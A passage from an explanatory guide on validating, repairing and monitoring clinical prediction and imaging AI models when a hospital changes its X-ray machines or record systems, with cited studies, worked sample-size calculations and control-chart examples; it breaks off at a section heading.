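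The formula requires a guess at the model's sensitivity, and a guess that is too high gives too small a sample. If the sensitivity on portable radiographs turns out to be 80%, the same margin requires 246 sick patients. Repeated radiographs of one patient do not count as separate patients, which matters in intensive care, where some patients are X-rayed every day. If the hospital expects one patient in ten to lack a usable CT scan, it should start with 155 sick patients to end up with 139.

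Even with 139 sick patients in each group, the difference in sensitivity between portable and fixed X-rays has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The hospital could detect a very large drop in sensitivity on portable X-rays but could easily miss a drop from 90% to 85%.

Specificity rarely determines how many patients a validation study needs, because most patients are healthy. Calibration is harder to estimate. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) simulated tests of a perfectly calibrated COVID-19 model on 100 patients at a time. Among patients with a predicted risk of 90%, the observed frequency of worsening ranged from about 60% to 100% by chance alone. They calculate that properly testing this model's AUROC takes 347 patients, while testing its calibration slope takes 949, including 408 whose condition worsened. The calibration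 slope shows whether predicted risks are too extreme or not extreme enough.

A common rule of thumb is to include at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without, or 200 of each for a calibration curve. Riley and colleagues consider this only a starting point, because the right number depends on the model and the setting. For example, measuring calibration takes more patients when their predicted risks are close together, as they may be in an intensive care unit where everyone is very ill. The group's free software, pmvalsampsize, calculates the number needed. If a hospital's data already exist, the group recommends that the hospital calculate, before paying for the data, how precise the result will be.

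### What a good AUROC can hide

The overall AUROC can mislead a hospital even when it has collected data from enough patients. As earlier sections showed, a model can achieve a high AUROC by recognizing which machine took the image, and a uniform shift in its scores can triple recalls without changing the AUROC.

AUROC also depends on which patients without the disease are in the test set. Suppose a pneumonia model has an AUROC of 0.75 when the patients without pneumonia have other lung diseases, and 0.99 when they are healthy people having a routine check. If 90% of the patients without pneumonia are having routine checks, the overall AUROC is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.97. At the bedside, where perhaps 10% are that healthy, it is 0.77, even if the model and the machine are the same. Lasko and colleagues warn that a developer could exploit this effect by filling a test set with easy cases.

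Even when AUROC changes little, staff may also see a larger change in the share of flagged patients who develop the condition. In Michigan, AUROC fell by only 0.011 between the 2019–20 data and the live run. With the threshold fixed on earlier data, the share of flagged patients who caught the infection fell from 3.6% to 2.6%, or from one in 28 to one in 38.

A small average drop in performance can also hide a larger drop at one hospital. Across the three German hospitals and three conditions in Sun's study, the average AUROC at discharge was 0.948 on archived data and 0.942 on live data. At one hospital, however, the AUROC for predicting delirium at the end of the first day fell from 0.853 to 0.809. The time of measurement affected AUROC more than the switch from archived to live data. The average live AUROC was 0.831 at the end of the first day, when doctors could still prevent some of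 these conditions, and 0.942 at discharge, when most of the chance to do so had passed.

Overall accuracy has the same weakness. Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues compared two X-ray tools that had equal overall accuracy for fluid around the lungs, even though tool B had poor sensitivity on portable radiographs.

### Run the model silently

A silent run tests whether the right data arrive in time on an ordinary day, which a replay cannot test. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* describes the usual arrangement, in which the hospital logs the model's output and later compares it with the patients' outcomes.

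Its value is clear from a test at University College London Hospitals. *Development of a machine learning model to predict intensive care unit bed* (Hunter, Vaidya and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that predict which patients will need intensive care after planned surgery. The simpler model used 31 routine inputs, while the fuller one used 38, including information from booking forms and preoperative assessments. The researchers added up the individual predictions to forecast how many beds each of three sites would need the next day. The table gives the typical error in beds.

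| Site | Simpler model, archived data | Fuller model, archived data | Simpler model, live data | Fuller model, live data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.10 | 0.98 | 1.28 | 1.37 |
| B | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.46 | 1.62 |
| C | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.96 |

The fuller model performed at least as well as the simpler one at every site on archived data, but worse at every site on live data. The booking and assessment fields were 85–95% complete in the archive but only 45–55% in the live data, because staff had not yet filled them in. A hospital that relied on the archived test would have chosen the wrong model. The live data came from a silent run of only three weeks and 710 operations, so the exact error figures are uncertain, but the missing fields are a convincing explanation for the fuller model's worse results.

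The hospital must also test the version of the model it will run. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation of an automated machine learning postoperative mortality* describes a model that predicts death after surgery. The full version used 58 inputs and had an AUROC of 0.925. The version that ran on live data used 32 inputs and had an AUROC of 0.874, which is the figure that applies to patients. Because both the inputs and the data changed, the comparison does not show which caused the drop.

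A hospital can instead show clinicians the scores from the start and measure accuracy as they work, as the German hospitals did. Patients may benefit sooner, and the hospital learns how staff react. At one of the German hospitals, clinicians left 134 comments on kidney injury alerts, and in 38% of them said they already knew about the risk. But if a doctor acts on a correct alert and prevents the injury, the alert counts as a false alarm. A silent run avoids this problem and keeps faults in the feed from harming anyone. For a first run on new technology, these advantages usually justify the delay.

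The right length for the run depends on what is being tested. A few weeks may be enough to reveal missing fields or an implausible number of alerts. Rare faults take longer to appear. The Michigan feed failed on 10 of 356 days, and a problem with admission data that began in mid-December delayed some of it until February. Measuring accuracy can take the longest. At Michigan's infection rate, it would take about nine months to observe 139 infections. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month run at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, with 1,052 admissions and results grouped by month, which makes a sudden change easier to notice.

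### Decide by criteria set in advance

People who have spent a year on a model will be tempted to accept whatever result they get. At the Duke Institute for Health Innovation in North Carolina, teams set performance targets with clinicians before they develop a model, and compare those targets with current practice. According to *Accelerating health system innovation*, they consider workload and cost as well as accuracy, including the number of alerts per shift, the time needed to assess each one and the cost of a missed case. A model moves on to a silent run only if it passes the tests on past data.

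The criteria for transferring an X-ray model to portable machines could look like this. The numbers are illustrations, and clinicians should set their own.

| Question | Example of a criterion | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Do the images arrive correctly? | No inverted or cropped images in a sample of 300 | Comparison of inputs |
| Do patients keep the same result? | At most 2% cross the threshold when software processes the same exposure in the old and new way | Replay |
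| Does the model find the disease? | Sensitivity of at least 80%, on portable and fixed radiographs separately | Local patients with known diagnoses |
| Can staff handle the alerts? | At most four per shift | Silent run |
| Does the feed work every day? | Scores for 99% of eligible patients | Silent run |

A criterion such as "at least 80%" also needs a rule for handling uncertainty. A strict rule requires the whole 95% confidence interval to lie above 80%. With 139 sick patients, the model has to flag at least 120 of them, and a model with a true sensitivity of 90% would pass more than nine times in ten. With 39 sick patients, it has to flag at least 35, and the same model would fail about one time in three. The hospital could require only that the measured value exceed 80%, but it would then accept many models whose true sensitivity is below 80%. A larger sample reduces both the risk of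 rejecting a good model and the risk of accepting a poor one.

A model can be approved for only some departments. In Germany, the criteria differed by condition, and the researchers checked them for each department and allowed the model to produce alerts only where it had passed.

### When to pool data or decline the transfer

A small hospital that has 40 patients a year with the disease on portable radiographs would need three and a half years to collect 139, and the machine's software would probably change before then. If it pooled its cases with three similar hospitals, it could reach 139 in less than 11 months.

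Pooling validation data makes sense if the hospitals use the same model of imaging machine, software version and settings, and establish the diagnosis in the same way. They should still look at each hospital's results, since a pooled figure can hide a site where the AI model fails. Each hospital also has to compare inputs, replay cases and run the AI model silently, because a partner's data cannot reveal a fault in its own feed. These checks can reveal many faults without a large number of diagnoses.

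For models that use health records, test results from other hospitals are a poor substitute for local ones. When Sun's team applied each German model to live data from the other hospitals, the average AUROC fell from 0.942 to 0.863, and the largest drop was 0.205, even though all the models had the same design and processed their inputs in the same way. Most of the researchers worked for Dedalus, which sells a tool for training a separate model at each hospital, so the result helps the company make its case. But other researchers also found losses when they moved models between hospitals.

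Regulatory approval does not provide the missing local evidence either. According to HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026), researchers could link only 2.5% of 1,357 AI devices authorized in the United States to a registered prospective trial. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) describes the lack of local evidence on performance, equity and safety as a major gap in knowledge.

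A hospital should decline the transfer if a missed case could cause serious harm and it cannot gather enough cases to measure sensitivity, even with partners. It should also decline if the supplier will not provide the scores or announce software updates, if the new system lacks an important input, or if no staff member has time to investigate a fault. Declining may have little effect where radiologists read every image anyway, but where the model already does work that nobody else has time for, the hospital needs a plan for that work before it switches off the old equipment. Sometimes it can keep the model for fixed radiographs and exclude portable ones, provided it checks that the portable images do not reach the model.

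## Choosing a repair when validation fails

When a model fails validation, the hospital should look for the repair that takes the least work and can still fix the failure it found. Correcting one item code may take an engineer an hour, whereas retraining an imaging model can take months of collecting diagnoses. The table lists repairs from least to most demanding, with withdrawing the model as the last resort.

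| Repair | Failure it can cure | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the mapping or data feed | An input is missing, in the wrong unit or wrongly processed | Someone who can trace the fault |
| Recalibrate | The ranking is good but the risks are too high or too low | A few hundred patients with known outcomes |
| Translate codes into shared concepts | Many codes differ between the two record systems | A vocabulary that covers both, and one round of retraining |
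| Standardize the images | Brightness, contrast or sharpness has changed | Images from both machines |
| Retrain or fine-tune | The ranking has worsened although the inputs are correct | Many local diagnoses |
| Train the model to ignore the technology | The model relies on the machine | Training data that record the machine or view |
| Withdraw the model | None of the above works | Another way to do the model's job |

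If only the number of alerts is wrong, a new decision threshold is enough.

The order also matters because a later repair can hide a fault that an earlier one would have removed. Suppose a faulty feed halves every predicted risk, and the hospital doubles the risks to compensate. When an engineer corrects the fault a year later, every risk will be twice as high as it should be. The hospital should therefore finish the mapping review and replay past cases again before it adjusts the model.

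### Recalibrating the risks

Logistic recalibration replaces each predicted risk p with a corrected risk p′:

logit(p′) = a + b · logit(p),

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)) is the natural logarithm of the odds. The number a moves all the risks up or down. The number b spreads them out if it is above 1 and pulls them together if it is below 1.

Suppose a model predicts an average risk of 20% after a migration, but only 10% of patients have the outcome. With b = 1,

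a = logit(0.10) − logit(0.20) = −2.20 + 1.39 = −0.81.

A patient with a predicted risk of 30% has a logit of −0.85. Adding −0.81 gives −1.66, which is a risk of 16%. The correction multiplies every patient's odds by 4/9. The value −0.81 was calculated as if all patients had the average risk. Software fits a and b to individual patients' outcomes, so the fitted a will differ somewhat from −0.81.

If the model's predictions are right on average but too extreme, b needs to change instead. With a = 0 and b = 0.5, a prediction of 90% becomes 75% and a prediction of 10% becomes 25%.

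Recalibration needs far fewer patients than retraining because it estimates only one or two numbers, but too small a sample still makes the correction imprecise. With 400 patients, 40 of whom have the outcome, the margin of error for a is roughly 0.33, so the predicted 30% could be corrected to anything from 12% to 21%.

Recalibration cannot restore a ranking that the model has lost. As long as b is positive, a patient with a higher p also has a higher p′, so the AUROC stays the same. The invented model that lost heart rate and lactate in a migration gave a very sick patient a risk of 8%, and it now gives 8% to every patient of that age. If 30% of them deteriorate, recalibration can raise the 8% to 30%, and the model would then pass a calibration check. But a patient with dangerously high lactate would still get the same score as one with normal lactate, because the model never received the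 lactate values.

A hospital can recalibrate the model separately for portable and fixed radiographs. This can change how the model ranks two patients imaged on different types of machine, and so improve the AUROC for the whole hospital, but it cannot change the ranking among patients imaged on the same type.

### Aligning scores without diagnoses

Percentile matching, which Roschewitz and colleagues tested on mammograms, needs only the model's scores, so it can be used before the outcomes needed for recalibration are available. If 95% of women scored below 0.30 on the old machine and 95% score below 0.45 on the new one, a score of 0.45 from the new machine becomes 0.30. Like recalibration, this leaves the AUROC unchanged.

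Alignment can repair calibration as well as the threshold. On one new scanner, it reduced the average gap between predicted risks and observed frequencies from 0.29 to 0.14, compared with 0.13 on the original scanner. The method therefore carries over the original scanner's calibration, including its errors.

Roschewitz and colleagues also simulated a service that gradually replaces one scanner with another. Every week they fitted a separate correction for each scanner, using its images from the previous two weeks, and sensitivity and specificity stayed balanced throughout. The same procedure adapted quickly to a simulated software update that sharpened the images. The method can treat a real rise in disease as a scanner effect, so the researchers suggest waiting a few days before applying each correction while staff check whether the patient population has changed. They add that any automatic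 change to an approved medical device must stay within what its maker has agreed with regulators.

### Translating codes into shared concepts

When a whole record system changes, correcting codes one by one may be impractical. Developers can instead build the model on a standard vocabulary that both systems can use, as the experts in Boston did with their 68 handmade groups.

Kiser, Eilbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Standard Vocabularies to Improve Machine Learning Model Transferability*, tested whether models that detect infections in the 30 days after surgery could transfer between two health systems in Utah. They trained the models on 70% of 5,775 operations at the University of Utah, which uses Epic record software, and tested them on 15,434 operations at Intermountain Healthcare, which used Cerner. Of the 9,559 diagnosis, drug and laboratory codes in the University of Utah data, 45%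 never appeared at Intermountain. The researchers then combined the codes into 805 broader groups from standard vocabularies, all of which appeared at both health systems.

| Infection | Raw codes, Utah | Raw codes, Intermountain | Groups, Utah | Groups, Intermountain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical wound | 0.906 | 0.763 | 0.904 | 0.833 |
| Pneumonia | 0.953 | 0.683 | 0.994 | 0.973 |
| Sepsis | 0.964 | 0.890 | 0.948 | 0.883 |
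| Urinary tract | 0.898 | 0.886 | 0.936 | 0.929 |

Grouping raised the AUROC at Intermountain for three of the four infections. For sepsis, the loss between hospitals was smaller with groups only because the grouped model was already worse in Utah. The large gain for pneumonia is uncertain, since only 44 patients in Utah had it and the raw and grouped models used different algorithms. The models also had access to codes entered after the infection began, so they detected infections that had already happened, which is easier than predicting them.

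Leaving out the codes that Intermountain did not use is simpler than grouping, and it achieved most of grouping's improvement for pneumonia and about half for wound infections. For urinary infections, it increased the loss. When the researchers grouped one kind of data at a time for wound infections, drugs and diagnoses mattered most and laboratory tests least.

Using a shared vocabulary does not correct a model's alert threshold. Kiser and colleagues also report the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the sick patients and raises few false alarms. For sepsis with grouped codes, the F1 score fell from 0.42 in Utah to 0.09 at Intermountain, although the AUROC was still 0.88. A hospital that checked only the AUROC would have installed an alert that was almost useless at its existing threshold.

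An official conversion table is not always enough. *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* reports that 27% of diagnosis codes had a convoluted mapping from ICD-9 to ICD-10, and 3% had none. Although the study converted all its old codes with the official table, a model trained on data up to 2013 lost accuracy rapidly after the switch to ICD-10. Cutting each code to its first three characters, which identify the disease category, gave a higher AUROC than using the full codes.

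Building the shared vocabulary takes the most work. Clinical experts have traditionally had to review every local concept by hand, according to *ArcMAP*, which describes software to speed up this review in Britain's National Health Service.

### Models that read names instead of codes

A foundation model for health records learns general patterns from millions of past events, and developers adapt it to particular predictions. Most of these models can use only the codes in their training data. Several recent ones take the name of each event as text input, so "heart rate" has the same meaning under any code.

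The most careful test, reported in *PORTER* (Guo, Vettese and colleagues, 2026), took place at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The model, also called PORTER, uses a small language model trained on biomedical terms to turn each event's name into a list of numbers, so that names with similar meanings get similar numbers. A separate component handles the measured value. If the laboratory supplies a normal range, this component records the value's position relative to that range, with 0 at the bottom and 1 at the top. Changing the unit then makes no difference, as long as the range changes with it. The thyroid result of 18 from the previous section would be recorded as 1.2 on the old analyzer, which is above normal, and 0.7 on the new one, which is within the normal range.

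To isolate the effect of names, Guo and colleagues replaced the standard names of all events with the hospital's own for the same patients. The two sets of names shared only two descriptions. The researchers also moved the model to the Boston records. The table gives the average AUROC over 74 predictions in Toronto and 36 in Boston.

| Records | PORTER | Similar model with fixed codes | Fixed-code model trained on the target records |
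|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto, standard names | 0.884 | 0.884 | Same model |
| Toronto, hospital's own names | 0.848 | Could not run | 0.873 |
| Boston | 0.823 | 0.810 | 0.848 |

PORTER kept most of its accuracy when the names changed. In Boston, its advantage over the fixed-code model was small, even though that model discarded 69% of events as unrecognized.

The researchers describe this as transfer without retraining, which is true only of the foundation model. For each prediction, they fitted a simple classifier on top, using patients recorded under the new names whose outcomes they knew. When they replaced the language model with random numbers, so that PORTER could not tell that two names meant the same thing, the average AUROC under the new names was still 0.780. The locally fitted classifier therefore accounts for much of the performance. On the first day after a migration, a hospital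 has no patients with known outcomes recorded under the new names, unless it has already converted its old records.

Foundation models that rely on fixed codes still need mapping. Nicora, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-continental generalizability of EHR foundation model*, used a model trained at Stanford to predict the length of 81,371 stays at a hospital in Pavia, Italy. They could translate 98% of the diagnosis codes into codes in the model's vocabulary, but only 69% of the laboratory codes and 36% of the drug codes. With a locally trained predictor added, the foundation model explained 70.5% of the variation in length of stay (measured on a logarithmic scale). Counting each patient's codes explained 68.5%, and did better in the rehabilitation wards. The typical error was about three days either way, which Nicora and colleagues consider too large for clinical use.

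Other results are encouraging but less direct. *Multi-lingual Multi-institutional Electronic Health Record based Predictive Model* (2026) reports that writing out intensive care records as text let one model learn from hospitals with different codes and table layouts, without anyone matching the fields. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* describes a hospital language model that predicted readmissions in Boston almost as well after fine-tuning on New York data as after fine-tuning on Boston data (a 1.2% difference in AUROC). *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (2026) does not test transfer between datasets, leaving that to future work.

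These models give a hospital facing a migration now a reason to ask suppliers whether their product uses names or codes. The hospital still needs the mapping review, because a language model cannot recover a blood result that never arrives, even though it can interpret an unfamiliar name.

### Standardizing the images

Correcting images from the new machine to look like those from the old one serves the same purpose as a shared vocabulary does for records. *Learning to Harmonize Cross-vendor X-ray Images by Non-linear Image Dynamics Correction* (2025) uses a small network to learn a tone curve, which changes each brightness level to another by the same rule across the whole image. In a test on classifying breast density, adding layers to this network improved results on the validation images but worsened them on the test images. The larger networks had begun to fit the particular patients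 in the training data, which lacked the least and most dense breasts, so the simplest correction that works is the safest choice.

A tone curve can undo a change in contrast, but it cannot recover detail lost to noise or correct the size of a magnified heart. If the new machine is used for sicker patients, matching the overall brightness of its images to the old ones could also make cloudy lungs look clearer than they are.

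Imaging the same object on both machines avoids this last problem. *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) does this for microscope slides, using control images from the slide being corrected. The correction brought a model's internal representations of the same tissue on different scanners 16% to 39% closer together. Closer representations do not guarantee the same diagnosis, so a hospital would still need to compare the scores. For X-ray software, reprocessed raw exposures can serve the same purpose.

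### Retraining on local data

If the inputs are correct and the ranking is still poor, the model needs training on the new data. Fine-tuning, which continues the training of an existing model, usually needs fewer cases than training a new one. Retraining only the part that processes the machine's images, as De Fauw and colleagues did with the eye-scan model, can need even fewer.

Training a model on images from a new scanner can make it less accurate on images from the old one, which matters if both remain in use. *Dynamic memory to alleviate catastrophic forgetting in continual learning with medical imaging* describes a way to prevent this by keeping a varied selection of old images and mixing them into the training as new ones arrive. The model stayed accurate on all the scanners it had been trained on, and images from one scanner also improved its results on others.

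After a hospital changes codes, it has many patients recorded in the old codes and few in the new ones. *Stable clinical risk prediction* uses both groups by giving more weight to earlier patients whose codes resemble those of patients from the first three months after the switch. This improved every model in the study, for both heart failure and stroke. The method depends on a usable conversion between the two sets of codes. Without one, retraining soon after a migration may achieve little, as happened with the Boston models that used raw codes.

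Retraining also works better when someone has identified what changed. After their kidney model performed poorly in its silent trial, Kwong and colleagues added the patient's age and the affected side as inputs. The AUROC rose only slightly and the other measures did not improve, which suggests that changes in age and side were not the main cause of the poor performance.

### Training a model to ignore the view

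If a model relies on cues from the imaging machine, more data of the same kind may only reinforce that reliance. Janizek and colleagues tried to remove it by training two networks against each other. The first estimates the risk of pneumonia from a chest X-ray. The second, called the adversary, receives only that estimate and predicts whether the image is AP or PA.

1. Train the pneumonia network in the usual way.
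2. Hold it fixed, and train the adversary to guess the view from the pneumonia score.
3. Continue training the adversary for one full pass through the data.
4. Hold the adversary fixed, and adjust the pneumonia network slightly on one small batch of images, so that it predicts pneumonia well and the adversary guesses badly.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the adversary does no better than chance and the pneumonia network stops improving.

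In step 4, the pneumonia network tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

loss = −ln P(correct diagnosis) + ln P(correct view).

The first probability comes from the pneumonia network and the second from the adversary. If the adversary gives the correct view a probability of 90%, the second term is −0.11. If it can only guess, the probability is 50% and the term falls to −0.69, which lowers the loss. The network could also lower the loss by making the adversary choose the wrong view, but the adversary would learn to reverse its guesses in the next round. The only lasting solution is a score that contains no information about the view.

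The researchers trained the model on Stanford images, with none from Boston, and tested it in Boston. They compared their method with three simpler ones. The first, matching, discarded 77,117 AP images of patients without pneumonia so that pneumonia was equally common in both views. The second, weighting, showed the network some images more often than others to try to achieve the same balance. The third gave the network the true view as an extra input during training, then set that input to its average for every patient in Boston.

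| Training method | AUROC, Stanford | AUROC, Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.791 | 0.703 |
| Adversarial | 0.747 | 0.739 |
| View as an extra input | 0.793 | 0.715 |
| Matching | 0.684 | 0.689 |
| Weighting | 0.685 | 0.648 |

Adversarial training nearly eliminated the drop in performance between hospitals and gave the best result in Boston. The same software labeled both collections, so a difference in labeling is unlikely to explain the results. Matching did poorly, probably because it discarded 35% of the training images. The evidence comes from only one disease and one outside hospital, and it concerns the X-ray view, which only partly identifies portable machines.

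### What the model gives up

The choice of machine carries information about how ill the patient is. A model that doesn't use the machine type loses that information, which can make it less accurate where it already works. In the table, for example, the adversarial model's AUROC at Stanford was 0.044 lower than the ordinary model's.

In this case, though, the ordinary model had learned Stanford's reversed pattern, with more pneumonia in PA images, which would mislead it in most hospitals. Even when a model learns the usual pattern, a doctor may count the patient's severity twice, as with the hip-fracture model. If severity improves the prediction, developers can add it through a direct measurement such as blood oxygen, which means the same thing after the hospital buys new machines. The objection does hold for a model that will stay at one hospital with the same equipment and ward policies,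 and ordinary training is the better choice there.

The method has another drawback when disease is much more common among patients imaged on one machine. A score that contains no information about the machine must flag the same share of patients on both. In the earlier example, 40 of 100 patients with portable radiographs were sick, compared with 5 of 100 with fixed ones. If the model raises 45 alerts, matching the total number of sick patients, 22 or 23 must fall in each group. It will then miss at least 17 of the sick patients imaged on the portable machine, however well it can detect disease. At Stanford, where pneumonia was rare in both views, this effect was small. Elsewhere, developers could train the adversary only on patients without pneumonia. The score would then have to be independent of the machine among those patients, but could still be higher overall on the machine with more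 disease.

### General methods against ordinary training

Janizek and colleagues knew what they wanted the model to ignore, but other methods aim to make a model robust without anyone specifying what has changed. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* compared several of these methods on intensive care records from Boston, treating each three-year period as a separate setting. One method gives more weight in training to the period in which the model does worst, and another favors relationships that hold in every period. Three more, including a form of adversarial training, train the model to represent patients from different periods in similar ways.

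The models were trained on data from 2008–2016 and tested on predicting death, long stays, sepsis and the need for a ventilator in 2017–2019. Some were also trained on data from up to 1,500 patients from the later period, without their outcomes. No method was consistently better than ordinary training on 2008–2016 data. Some results were significantly better and others significantly worse, but all the differences were small. The table shows how this would affect sepsis alerts among 100 patients in 2017–2019, with a threshold of 10%.

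| Training data and method | Missed, of 11 with sepsis | False alarms, of 89 without |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010, ordinary | 5 | 32 |
| 2008–2016, ordinary | 3 | 29 |
| 2008–2016 and 1,500 recent patients without outcomes, adversarial | 3 | 28 |
| 2017–2019, ordinary | 4 | 23 |

Newer data helped more than a more sophisticated method. Extending the training data to 2016 raised the AUROC by up to 0.049, but it was still up to 0.071 below that of a model trained on patients from 2017–2019.

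All these records came from MetaVision, so the comparison does not directly test a migration. Adversarial training may have helped with X-rays and not here because the X-ray model had one known shortcut to unlearn, while the calendar period reflects every change in patients, treatment and coding at once, including changes that a good model should follow. A hospital should therefore be skeptical of a supplier who promises robustness to any shift, and ask which change the method addresses.

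### Withdrawing the model

A repaired model has to pass validation again, on patients whose data were not used in the repair. The number of patients this requires can determine whether a hospital repairs the model or withdraws it. If a hospital uses 139 sick patients to retrain a model, it needs another 139 to measure the new sensitivity to within 5 percentage points. The small hospital in the previous section, with 40 such patients a year, would need almost seven years to collect both groups.

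Unless such a hospital can share cases with others, it should try only repairs that need few diagnoses and withdraw the model if they fail. The reasons for declining a transfer are also reasons to withdraw the model, as is a failure that nobody can explain. The hospital can also keep the model for some machines only. It should set a deadline for the repair at the start, because staff who expect the model back soon have little reason to organize their work without it.

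## Going live and watching the model afterwards

A model that passed validation can still fail on the day the new technology goes live. An engineer may install a later software version than the one the hospital tested, or the new data feed may stop overnight. The hospital needs a plan for the days around the change and regular checks for as long as it uses the model.

### Who has to know

The people who plan a change often don't know that it could affect a model. Radiology managers buy X-ray machines, the laboratory replaces its own analyzers, and a manufacturer's engineers may update software remotely. In Grampian, researchers noticed the mammography upgrade only when they plotted recalls by month.

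A hospital can guard against this by keeping a list of the machines, software versions and item codes that each model uses. Nobody should schedule a change to anything on the list unless the person responsible for the model agrees. That person then informs the model's supplier, the clinicians who see its scores and the staff who would take over its work. Service contracts should require the same notice for remote updates.

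### Suspend the model or keep it running

If the hospital has validated the model on exactly the version it is about to install, the model can usually stay on while staff watch it closely. Otherwise the hospital should suspend it or run it silently. During an EHR migration, suspending the model for at least a few days is often safer even after a good replay, because patients' histories may still be arriving.

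The decision also depends on what happens without the model. If the model only determines which X-rays a radiologist reads first, suspending it causes little disruption. If it has replaced a second reader, the hospital has to find someone to do those readings. A hospital with several machines can upgrade one first, suspend the model only on that machine, and use the others for comparison.

The hospital also needs to be able to reverse the change, so it should save the old model version, threshold, mapping and feed settings, and record which of them belong together. Suppose it raises the threshold because images from a new machine score higher, then reinstalls the old software after a fault. Scores will drop again, and the model will miss patients until someone lowers the threshold. Moving to a new record system is harder to reverse because clinicians start entering new data within minutes.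 The usual fallback is to switch off the model and return to the procedure staff used before they had it.

Clinicians need to know when the model is off, because they could otherwise take the lack of alerts to mean that no patient is at risk. The screen should show "score unavailable" and the time of the last valid score, since an empty field or yesterday's score could mislead. During an outage, nurses can go back to a paper checklist of vital signs, and radiologists can go by the urgency written on the request. Everyone should have one phone number to call, day or night, about a score that makes no sense.

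Somebody also needs the authority to act on such a call. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports a talk by Marcus Schabacker, head of the patient-safety nonprofit ECRI. He questioned how much protection a nominal human review gives, since a clinician may only glance at the image. The article recommends that a hospital decide in advance who can override the model for one patient, who can suspend it across a unit, and who can declare it safe to use again. It also suggests testing this arrangement with drills. According to the privacy association IAPP, an organizational chart is not enough, and the hospital should be able to show a named reviewer, the event that triggers an intervention, and a record of what people did.

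This invented schedule is for new software on one of a hospital's ten X-ray machines.

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Six weeks before | The engineer gives the exact version number, and the hospital replays stored exposures through it |
| Two weeks before | The person responsible decides whether the model stays on, and clinicians learn the date and the fallback |
| The day before | Staff save the old settings and the usual alert rate for each machine |
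| The day of the change | Someone records the time, checks the installed version and inspects the first 20 images as the model receives them |
| The first two weeks | Staff review missing scores and alerts every day |
| One to three months later | The hospital measures accuracy on patients whose diagnosis it now knows |

### Inputs, alerts and outcomes

Changes in the model's inputs give the earliest warning of a problem. Software can count missing values every day, compare medians and ranges with those from before the change, and read the metadata in image files. It should count missing values before the feed replaces them with averages. A new version number in an image header is reason enough to investigate, even without statistical evidence.

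Input checks can raise too many alarms. If a model has 100 inputs and the software tests each one daily with a 5% chance of a false alarm, staff will get about five false alarms a day. With limits at three standard deviations, they will get about one every four days. Input checks can also miss a real problem. If a new treatment makes a high lactate less dangerous, the lactate values may look the same as before while the predicted risks become too high.

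The alert rate is easy to measure and reflects only the changes that affect the model's decisions. But it stays the same if the model flags the same number of patients and more of them are the wrong ones. In the first section's example, the model stopped flagging four sick patients and flagged four healthy ones instead. The number of alerts stayed at 30, but sensitivity fell from 75% to 55%. A rise in alerts can also be correct, for instance at the start of the flu season.

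Only outcomes show whether the model is still accurate, and they arrive late. Suppose its sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%. The expected drop reaches three standard deviations after

9 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.1² = 81 sick patients.

At the rate of infections in the Michigan study, collecting 81 cases would take about five months. The outcome data can also be misleading. If doctors order CT scans mainly for patients the model flags, the hospital will seldom learn about the patients the model missed. A migration may also have changed the codes that define the outcome.

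Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, whose study is described below, point out that checking accuracy on a sample with a set mix of images can miss a drop in accuracy when the mix in practice changes. In an X-ray version of their example, a hospital has radiologists check the model's results on 90 fixed and 10 portable radiographs every month, because that was once the usual mix. The model is right on 92% of the fixed images and 80% of the portable ones, so the check gives 91%. If nine in ten images later come from portable machines, the model's overall accuracy falls to 81%, but the monthly check still gives 91%.

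### An alert-rate chart

Suppose a hospital takes 400 chest X-rays a day and the model normally flags 5% of them. The expected number of alerts is 20 a day, with a standard deviation of

√(400 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 4.4.

Three standard deviations above the daily average of 20 is 33, so staff investigate whenever the model flags more than 33 images in a day. If nothing has changed, that will happen less than once a year. The chart should also have a lower limit, which here is 7.

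If a new machine raises the share of images flagged to 15%, the model flags about 60 a day, and the chart shows the increase on the first day. If the share rises only to 6%, the model flags about 24 a day, which is well within the limit, and only about 3% of days will exceed that limit.

Adding up the days helps, because the excess grows with the number of films while its standard deviation grows only with the square root. If the share rises by d, the expected excess reaches three standard deviations after

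n = 9 × 0.05 × 0.95 / d² films.

| Share flagged after the change | Expected alerts per day | Films needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 60 | 43 | under 1 day |
| 10% | 40 | 171 | under 1 day |
| 7% | 28 | 1,070 | 3 days |
| 6% | 24 | 4,300 | 11 days |
| 5.5% | 22 | 17,100 | 43 days |

Even then, the total has only about an even chance of exceeding the limit. For a 90% chance of detecting a rise to 6%, the hospital needs about 9,200 films, or 23 days.

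A cumulative sum chart avoids most of the extra false alarms that would come from testing a growing total every day. Each day, staff add the number of alerts to a running score and subtract 22, which is halfway between 20 and 24. If the result is negative, they reset it to zero. With a limit of 22 on the running score, the chart takes about 11 days on average to detect a rise to 6% and gives a false alarm less than once a year.

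A separate chart for each machine can show a change much sooner. Suppose the hospital has ten machines that each take 40 films a day, and an upgrade triples the share flagged on one of them from 5% to 15%. The share across the whole hospital rises only to 6%, and a hospital-wide chart takes 11 days to show the change. A chart for that machine alone shows it after 43 films, or about one day's work. Ten charts produce more false alarms than one, in this example about one a month in total.

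These figures assume that films are independent and that the usual rate is 5% every day. But intensive care patients have repeated X-rays, and weekends differ from weekdays. The hospital should set its limits from several weeks of its own data, collected before the change.

### Testing for shifts without diagnoses

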